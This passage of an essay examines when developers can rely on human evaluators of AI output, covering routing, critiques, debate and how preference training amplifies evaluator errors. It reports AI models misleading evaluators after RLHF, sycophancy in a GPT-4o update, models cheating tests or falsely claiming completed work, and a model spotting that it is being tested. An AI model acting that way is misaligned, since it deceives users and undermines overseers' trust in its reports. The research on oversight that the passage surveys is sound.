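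Time may also matter more for text than for chess. The amateurs had three minutes for a whole game, yet their blunder rate barely depended on the time remaining once they had more than about ten seconds. That is enough time to see a board with six pieces, but not to read a long answer. Skill may matter more too, since all the players knew the rules, while an evaluator who doesn't know a language can't judge a translation from it.

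For text, a developer would need signs of difficulty that are visible without the answer. The length of the source is one candidate, since Schmidtová and colleagues' crowd workers wrongly marked more errors when the hotel descriptions were longer. Another approach is to estimate difficulty from the verdicts themselves. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene that gives each evaluator an ability and each item an easiness:

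P(verdict is correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness))

When an able evaluator judges an easy item, the product of her ability and the item's easiness is large, and she is almost certain to be right. When the easiness is zero, everyone is guessing. GLAD estimates ability and easiness without an answer key, much as Dawid–Skene estimates the error tables, so it can identify items that people disagree about because they are hard, but not items that mislead almost everyone. If nine in ten able evaluators call a faulty answer sound, their verdicts look the same as those on an easy item that is sound.

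A developer who trains a model to predict evaluators' errors would also have to test it on people and tasks it wasn't trained on. A model can score well by learning that one evaluator is careless or that one question is hard, but neither fact helps with a new evaluator and a new question. Anderson and colleagues only studied moves from the 320,000 most common positions, and they don't report separate results for familiar and new players and positions. They present their conclusions as specific to chess and suggest asking the same questions about doctors and drivers.

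Their accuracy figures also come from a set in which half the moves were blunders. When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, and a model flags 75% of the wrong verdicts and 25% of the correct ones, only 14% of the flagged verdicts will be wrong. Someone who rechecked every flagged verdict would still find three-quarters of the errors while reviewing just over a quarter of all verdicts.

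## Deciding when to rely on a human evaluation

A prediction that an evaluator is probably wrong is useful only if the developer has a better option than accepting her verdict. He might ask someone else or use an AI evaluator. He should rely on the person when her judgment is worth more, after its cost, than the best alternative. If wrong verdicts do equal harm in both directions, he should choose her over the AI evaluator when:

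(her accuracy − AI evaluator's accuracy) × value of a right verdict over a wrong one > extra cost of asking her

Suppose a human evaluator is right on 90% of items of a certain kind, an AI evaluator is right on 80%, and the human's verdict costs $3 more. If a right verdict is worth $50 more than a wrong one, the human's extra accuracy is worth $5 per item, so it is worth paying for. If a right verdict is worth only $20 more, the extra accuracy is worth $2, and the AI evaluator is the better choice even though it makes more mistakes. This comparison requires each evaluator's accuracy on that kind of item.

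The AI evaluator is only one alternative, and the best choice depends on why the person's judgment is unreliable.

| Option | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the verdict | The evaluator is accurate enough on such items | Nobody catches her remaining mistakes |
| Give it less weight | The developer has other verdicts on the same item | Shared mistakes still add up |
| Ask another person | Errors are mostly random | A second person may repeat a systematic error |
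| Rest the evaluator | Her accuracy has fallen during the shift | Rest won't supply missing knowledge or evidence |
| Call an expert | The evaluator lacks knowledge | Experts cost more and may lack skill at this task |
| Use an AI evaluator | It is more accurate, or nearly as accurate and much cheaper | It has systematic errors of its own |
| Abstain | No available judgment is accurate enough | The item gets no verdict |
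| Change the task | An easier question would settle the hard one | The easier question may leave something out |

Multiplying the odds of independent verdicts is the same as adding up weights, where each verdict's weight is:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A verdict from a class that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one from a class that is right 55% of the time gets 0.2, so the first counts eleven times as much. Weighting the verdicts can give a different result from following the more reliable evaluator only when there are three or more evaluators, because with two the heavier verdict always wins.

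### A worked example of routing

Routing means sending each item to the evaluator, human or machine, that the developer expects to judge it best. Suppose a person judges 90% of the items in one half of a set correctly and 55% in the other half, while an AI evaluator judges 80% correctly in each half.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use the person | 72.5% |
| Always use the AI evaluator | 80% |
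| Route with a detector that sorts 80% of items correctly | 81.5% |
| Route perfectly | 85% |

The detector guesses which half an item belongs to. In the half that the person judges well, it sends her 80% of the items and gives the AI evaluator the rest, so accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80%, or 88%. In the other half, it is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 55%, or 75%. The average is 81.5%. If the detector sorts a share *s* of each half correctly, the general result is:

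overall accuracy = 67.5% + 17.5% × *s*

This exceeds the AI evaluator's 80% only if *s* is more than about 71%. A detector that sorts 65% of items correctly is clearly better than chance, but the developer who used it would get 78.9%, which is worse than using the AI evaluator for every item.

Sending the person an item she judges badly lowers the chance of a right verdict by 25 percentage points, while giving the AI evaluator an item she judges well lowers it by 10. The developer should therefore prefer a cautious detector. One that sends her 60% of the items she judges well and 10% of those she judges badly sorts 75% of items correctly, but its overall accuracy is 81.75%, slightly better than with the detector that sorts 80% correctly.

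Routing also gets harder to justify as AI evaluators improve. If a new AI evaluator is right on 88% of each half, perfect routing raises accuracy only to 89%. A detector must then sort more than 94% of items correctly to be worth using. Once the AI evaluator is right on more than 90% of each half, the developer gains nothing by sending items to this person.

Now suppose the developer can also call an expert who is right 95% of the time but costs too much to judge everything. If the developer already has verdicts from both the first person and the AI evaluator, and all errors are independent, the expert should start with their disagreements in the half that the person judges well. There, the person is right on 69% of the disagreements, so the expert improves accuracy on those items by 26 percentage points. In the half that the person finds hard, the AI evaluator is right on 77% of the disagreements,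 so the expert adds only 18 points.

### Routing on real data

A combination of people and AI is complementary if it does better than either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested for this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's AI model. High-quality evaluators had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated those labels as the ground truth.

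Their AI evaluator split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured the evaluator's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. They also had 475 people from an online recruitment site check the sentences, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 verdicts.

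| Accuracy | All sentences | The 280 on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |

Giving people those 280 sentences and the AI evaluator the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of sentences that went to people multiplied by people's advantage on them:

280 / 1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

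Both people and the AI evaluator were less accurate on these 280 sentences with low confidence scores than on the whole set, but the AI evaluator's accuracy fell much further. This kind of routing would fail if people and AI found the same sentences equally hard.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences could be smaller. But routing beat the AI evaluator across a range of cut-offs, so the gain is less likely to be due to a lucky choice.

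They then showed other people parts of the AI evaluator's work. On the 280 sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help, so seeing its work could have made them less accurate. Individuals in this round were right 69.3% of the time without help, while those who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other version produced a significant improvement. When people saw the verdict along with the reasoning, they did much better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong.

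With the evidence and a majority vote, people were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing reached 91.3% overall. Practice may explain part of this, because the researchers opened that round to all previous participants. In a later round, individuals working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer gave them a significant benefit, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A developer who measured the benefit of this help only once would have kept providing it after it stopped working.

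In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) divided the labelling of preference data between GPT-4o and humans. GPT-4o first chose the better response in every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then looked for pairs in which the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice barely higher than the other response, or lower. GPT-4o had probably mislabelled many of these. The researchers automatically reversed its labels in the most extreme cases, used human labels for the next most extreme, and trained a new reward model on the corrected data. They repeated this for several rounds.

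On a dataset of conversations, GPT-4o alone matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels on 6% of the data, the reward model matched those preferences 89.6% of the time. On a dataset of summaries, human labels on 7% of the data raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs, routing improved agreement 15.9 times as much per label on the conversations and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

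Xu and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the human preference, so their results show how to reproduce people's choices cheaply. If the people had favoured long answers, the method would have reproduced that preference too. The same limit applies to *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which describes a system that accepts a cheap model's verdict when the model is confident enough and otherwise passes the item to a stronger one. On one set of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a voting website, the system agreed with people more than 80% of the time while judging almost 80% of the items.

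### When people decide whether to trust the AI

Jain and colleagues' experiment used a fixed rule to determine who judged each sentence. In most research on people working with AI, the person instead sees the AI's answer and decides whether to use it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly:

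g = (average performance of the combination − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation of performance

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, with an average g of −0.23. On average, the developers of these systems would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%.

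Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the two examples, though it remains a hypothesis. It would also explain why routing by a rule can succeed where people's own decisions fail, because the developer doesn't need the weaker party to recognise its weakness. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with an uncertainty range from −0.42 to 0.87, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about routing.

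Evaluation may be an especially bad case, because marking an answer right or wrong is a choice from a fixed set of options. Tasks with that kind of choice had an average g of −0.27, while tasks in which people created something had a g of 0.19, though the 0.19 could be due to chance.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this comes from an exploratory comparison of experiments that also differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

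### Turning a hard judgment into an easier one

A developer can route items to evaluators unchanged. He can also change the question to one that an evaluator can answer even if she would judge the original item badly. Critiques, decomposition and debate are all meant to do this.

A critique points to a possible flaw, so the evaluator can check for that flaw instead of searching for one. Finding a security hole in a long program is hard, but checking whether line 40 lets a user open a forbidden file may be easy. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, which gave them known bugs to compare the critiques against.

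The critic caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced programmers did, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers who worked from its comments caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. People therefore helped mainly by rejecting false criticisms, which is worth doing if someone would otherwise waste time on them.

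A critique can't help with a flaw it doesn't mention. Suppose a critic points out 70% of the bugs in a piece of code, and an evaluator confirms 90% of those and finds 30% of the rest on her own. She will catch 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%, or 72% of the bugs. Three-quarters of the bugs she misses are ones the critic didn't mention. She may miss even more if she takes the critic's silence as a sign that the code is sound.

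Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. In iterated amplification, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes as a relative of debate, people do this splitting and developers train a model to give answers consistent with the pieces. Small errors can accumulate. If an argument has ten steps and an evaluator judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, she will judge all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Some questions also can't be split into parts that can be judged separately. An evaluator could approve every paragraph of a safety report without noticing that all its evidence depends on one assumption.

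In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the evaluator decides which gave the most true and useful information. In Irving and Askell's example about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The evaluator now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, instead of weighing climate, cost, flights and taste.

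With decomposition, someone must check every step, but a debate can lead the evaluator to a single disputed step. This works if the debaters can predict which arguments will win. In that case, the first debater's choice to bring up the passport is a sign that the other objections to Bali were weaker. If the debaters predict badly, they may never mention the flaw that matters.

### How able an evaluator must be for debate to help

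Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify an evaluator's existing tendencies, good or bad. Debate could make an evaluator less biased if she corrects her biases once someone exposes them, but more biased if she welcomes any argument for what she already believes, because debaters trained to win would learn to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture, based on what they call "only intuition", that debate works for evaluators above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. The range of ability between failure and success could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong evaluators often fall below it.

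Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people in five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false statement. In the main debate experiment, people chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another experiment, people questioned a single AI adviser that had to defend a statement that was false half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

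People started below 50% in the debate experiment partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. If a debate had only shaken those beliefs and left everyone guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The reported percentages imply that only about 90 people judged these debates, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the gap between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance. Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy further.

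Under the decision rule, a developer would still use an AI evaluator for these questions, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85% of the time before they read any debate. The way the researchers balanced participants' beliefs makes the comparison a little unfair to people, but the gap is large.

The AI evaluators also provide a rough test of the threshold conjecture, because they differ in ability and judged debates on the same questions. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading debates, while GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. A threshold between them would produce this pattern. But Claude Sonnet 4 started at about the same level as GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. People started far lower than either and improved. If there is a threshold, accuracy before the debate doesn't show who is above it. The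 relevant ability may be following an argument and changing one's mind, which Carro and colleagues didn't measure separately.

Some of their results do look like amplification. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when they instructed it to hold a true belief about the topic, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when instructed to hold a false belief. A model instructed to believe something may not respond to arguments as a person who really believes it would.

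Other tests with people also had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time with debate, while AI models imitating people of various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people who saw one argument for each verdict did no better than people without help. That was a weak version of debate, since the model was not trained to argue both sides and people had to read at least twice as much text as in any other condition.

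Debate also needs to beat the simpler method of letting people consult a good model that can choose which answer to argue for. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human evaluators using a scalable oversight method did better than people who consulted a frontier model in this way. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether debate beats this method, because their adviser had to defend an assigned statement.

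Judging a stronger AI may require a more able evaluator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues of four games that represent oversight. Debate succeeded more often than the other methods at the same gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger. An evaluator who is good enough to judge today's debaters may therefore be unable to judge stronger ones reliably.

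### Items that nobody judges well

Abstaining when confidence is low raises the accuracy of the remaining verdicts. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates in two of their experiments, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but these were only 27.6% of all verdicts. A developer who kept only those would have no human judgment on nearly three-quarters of the items.

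The missing items are mostly the hard ones, where developers most need oversight. If a developer trains a model only on items that people judge well, the correct answer and the answer that people find convincing will nearly always be the same, so the model could get high ratings by learning to produce either. The two differ more often on the hard items, but the developer has no verdicts there to show which one the model has learned.

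One reply is that what a model learns on easy items may carry over to hard ones. A pupil who learns long division on three-digit numbers can usually divide ten-digit numbers, because the procedure is the same. The developer also loses little by discarding verdicts that are close to guesses. When errors are random, the information in a verdict between two options is roughly proportional to (2 × accuracy − 1)². This is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.01 at 55%, so 64 verdicts at 55% accuracy carry about as much information as one at 90%. If evaluators are right less than half the time, keeping their verdicts would train the model towards wrong answers.

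Whether a skill learned on easy cases carries over to difficult ones depends on the task, and a result from Xu and colleagues shows why it isn't safe to assume it will. When they ran their method without any human labels, each new reward model learned only from pairs that GPT-4o had probably labelled correctly, and after five rounds agreement with human preferences was still about 75%. Adding human labels on the difficult pairs raised it to 87.7% on the conversations and 83.7% on the summaries. However, GPT-4o made some mistakes even on the easy pairs, so training on careful human labels for those pairs might have carried over better.

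A developer can test this directly if he can get accurate verdicts on a small random sample of the hard items. He might ask a panel of experts to spend a day on each one, or run the experiment a proposal describes. If the model is right on 80 out of 100 such items, its accuracy on the rest is probably between about 72% and 88%. The sample must be random, so the experts can't pick the items that are easiest to check.

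People can't judge some items accurately in time, however much a developer spends. Irving and Askell think an AI system can usually take no action in such cases and leave the decision to further human deliberation. They admit this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed must steer left or right at once. A developer deciding whether to release a model can usually wait, but someone supervising a system that is already running may have only seconds to decide whether to stop it.

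## Why reliability can fail when AI is trained on the judgments

A developer who decides when to rely on an evaluator uses accuracy figures from earlier outputs. If he then trains a model on the evaluator's verdicts, the outputs change and the figures may no longer apply. The argument that they will be too optimistic has four steps:

1. Evaluators misjudge some kinds of output, and their mistakes lean in the same direction.
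2. Developers train the model to produce outputs that evaluators approve of.
3. The model therefore produces more of the outputs that evaluators wrongly approve.
4. Accuracy measured before the training therefore overstates accuracy afterwards.

### Which mistakes reach the model

The mistakes in the first step have to be systematic, because a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons mostly averages out random ones. Evidence that human labels contain many errors is therefore not enough. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on human labels for conversations and summaries, then reversed the labels that didn't match its predictions, 25% of one set and 20% of the other. Language models improved more when trained on the revised labels than on the originals, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

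The reward model had learned what evaluators usually prefer, so reversing the judgments that depart from that preference corrects careless slips but also overrules an evaluator who rightly rejected a fluent wrong answer that most of her colleagues would have approved. Better evidence of systematic mistakes comes from experiments such as the one by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowd workers missed more factual errors when the writing was assertive.

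The second step describes preference training, but developers also reward models for other things. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors it considers in choosing rewards. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer, so approval matters less. But automatic checks have gaps too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The argument applies most directly to fuzzy tasks, where there may be nothing to reward except someone's approval.

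### How training changes the mix of errors

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% contain obvious errors and 10% contain hidden ones. A developer trains the model to maximise the chance of approval without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

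new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the reward in this example is the chance that an evaluator approves the answer. The table compares two groups of evaluators. Both approve only 10% of obvious errors. The careful group approves 90% of correct answers and 70% of hidden errors. The misled group approves 70% of correct answers and 90% of hidden errors, perhaps because the wrong answers come with simpler explanations.

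| Evaluators and training | Answers correct | Answers approved | Evaluators' accuracy | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, before training | 60% | 64% | 84% | 75% |
| Careful, moderate training (β = 3) | 88% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Careful, strong training (β = 10) | 98% | 90% | 89% | 30% |
| Misled, before training | 60% | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, moderate training (β = 3) | 72% | 71% | 58% | 27% |
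| Misled, strong training (β = 10) | 45% | 81% | 37% | 10% |

When the model is trained on the careful evaluators' judgments, it makes far fewer errors, and the evaluators' overall accuracy rises slightly. They judge each kind of answer as well as before, but the share of errors they catch falls from 75% to 30% because training removes the obvious errors first and leaves the hidden ones.

Moderate training on the misled evaluators' judgments still improves the model by removing obvious errors, but strong training replaces correct answers with hidden errors. Approval from both groups rises throughout, so a developer who watches only approval can't tell whether the model is getting better or worse.

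The third step of the argument therefore needs a qualification. Training on approval makes the remaining errors harder to catch whenever evaluators catch some kinds of error more often than others, but it makes errors more common only if evaluators favour some errors over correct answers. The fourth step also depends on which figure the developer measured beforehand. For the careful group, overall accuracy is a fair guide to what happens later, but the share of errors caught, which is the figure a safety auditor needs, is far too optimistic.

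Shapira and colleagues work out the exact condition for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. If *p* is the share of answers that agree before training, then:

change in the share that agree = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*A* − *C*) / *Z*

*A* is the average of e^(β × reward) among the answers that agree, *C* is the same average among the others, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common only if *A* is larger than *C*. When training is weak, this means that answers that agree get a higher reward on average than the others. If the model almost never agreed with false beliefs before training, *p* is close to zero and the training changes little.

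Strong training can reverse the effect of weak training. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false belief and the other half correct it. Each correction gets a reward of 1. Of the answers that agree, 95% get 0, and 5% are so charming that they get 3. Corrections earn more on average, and at a training strength of β = 1, the share of answers that agree falls to 42%. At β = 2, the share rises to 74%, because stronger training gives more weight to the answers with the highest rewards. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would wrongly expect further training to keep reducing agreement.

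In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on many prompts but not all, and that the model's behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried. They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising. A developer could use this penalty only against a bias they already know about.

### Evaluators before and after training

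*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human evaluators, though the models it used are now old. People judged a model's outputs from before and after preference training. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY test, reduced to two options each, and argued for its answers. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, who could read the story but had only three minutes. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

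Wen and colleagues used three kinds of reward. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

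| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than guessing. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so evaluators were judging wrong answers to the same problems.

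The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all of the evaluators' tests. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on those tests. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

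Wen and colleagues also trained models using the known answers as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This supports the second step of the argument, because the harm came mainly from what the developers rewarded.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model received only about the first 480 during training. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward model received no story, so it couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that can't find the right answer and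 isn't rewarded for it can improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

They then repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model that reasoned step by step, and the Chatbot Arena reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

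The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that the researchers hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable for some real evaluations, but the human evaluators in the experiment did have the story. Hiding it from the reward model made correctness count for less in training than in the evaluators' judgments.

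The critique shows that the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary preference training, in which the model can usually find at least some correct answers. The experiment is still relevant to tasks that are too hard for both the model and whoever rewards it. The programming result is harder to dismiss. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

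Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how many of its wrong answers people would accept. As with the careful evaluators in the table above, a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch.

In a later experiment, approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after preference training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a test of political neutrality, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true) increased less. These results fit the third step of the argument, but they don't show that the misleading language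 caused the higher ratings. The training may have improved the answers in other ways that evaluators liked.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model generally did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.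 OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the training. If users reward agreement during training, they will probably also like an agreeable model when they try it. The expert testers had a different standard, since they knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can give a reply a thumbs-up as soon as she reads it, long before she finds out whether the advice was good.

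OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and did not report the effect of removing only the thumbs-up reward. The case also doesn't show that testers' hunches are generally reliable, because OpenAI did not say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI still committed to blocking future releases over such doubts, even when users react well.

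Feedback from users may be more prone to this problem than feedback from paid evaluators. Users rate replies to their own messages, so an agreeable reply flatters the person grading it. Paid evaluators often grade conversations in which the model agrees with someone else. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' results show how much this happens when the feedback comes from paid evaluators.

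### Errors unlike those people make

As AI systems take over more research, evaluators will have to judge more work produced by AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that they will miss more errors in this work than in comparable work by people, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

One reason is that AI developers optimise a model for reviewers' approval much more directly than human researchers, who also want their colleagues' approval, are optimised for it. The errors that remain will tend to be those reviewers don't notice, and further training could make them even harder to see.

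AI systems may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. For example, an AI agent might store a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model could see the name and infer that it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. The skills an evaluator has learned from years of human mistakes may not transfer to AI mistakes, just as one of Russell and colleagues' best detectors of AI text failed on articles by o1-Pro.

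Some arguments may depend on concepts that people can't understand. Others may be easy to follow one at a time but arrive so quickly that reviewers have to rush. Copies of the same model share training data and ways of reasoning, so their papers are more likely than papers by different people to share a flaw, like the five safety tests that all depended on one assumption. Agents may eventually also design the measures of success for other agents' research, so a flaw in one measure could affect every project that uses it.

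These are predictions, and the paper concedes that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. Unfamiliar errors can also stand out. For example, careful researchers rarely cite books that don't exist, but a librarian could catch that error in a minute. The paper suggests giving AI agents the records of completed research projects whose results were published after the models' training cutoff. The known results would provide a ground truth, and experimenters could also use them to compare how often reviewers miss human and AI errors.

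In most research, a mistake that reviewers miss will be found when someone builds on the work. The main concern in the paper is that in AI safety, the mistake may be found too late. If reviewers wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the error.

### Turning a 1% error rate into 40%

In May 2025, UK AISI published a post on how debate might handle systematic human error. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. What this assumption means depends on where the questions come from. They could come from the natural distribution, which is the mix of questions people ordinarily face, or from the induced distribution, which is the mix they face once trained AI systems determine what they are asked.

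Suppose that people answer 1% of ordinary questions wrong and the rest right. An AI system that has learned which questions these are, or only that asking them helps it win, draws 40% of its questions from that 1%. People now answer wrong 40% of the time, even though they are as good as before at every question and the original 1% was measured correctly.

The general limit is:

error rate on induced questions ≤ ε × *C*

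*C* is the largest factor by which any kind of question has become more common. Here the troublesome questions went from 1% to 40% of the total, so *C* is 40. If *C* had been at most 5, the error rate would have been at most 5%. But *C* can be very large for questions that people almost never ask, and a debate about advanced research may contain many of those.

AISI points out that developers can always observe the induced distribution, because they can see which questions the trained debaters ask. They could therefore pay experts to answer a sample of those questions carefully. This would give an up-to-date error rate if the experts are right, but the next round of training could change the questions again.

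### Letting a debater overrule people

The post's proposed remedy is to let one debater replace some of the human answers. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of questions. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to one of those questions, he may replace it with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. Suppose ε is 1% and she has ten separate arguments for her statement, any one of which would be enough. Each depends on a different kind of question that makes up 0.3% of ordinary questions. Bob can overrule the answers to three kinds, but seven arguments remain, so Alice wins. If she had only one argument, Bob would overrule the answers it depends on and she would lose.

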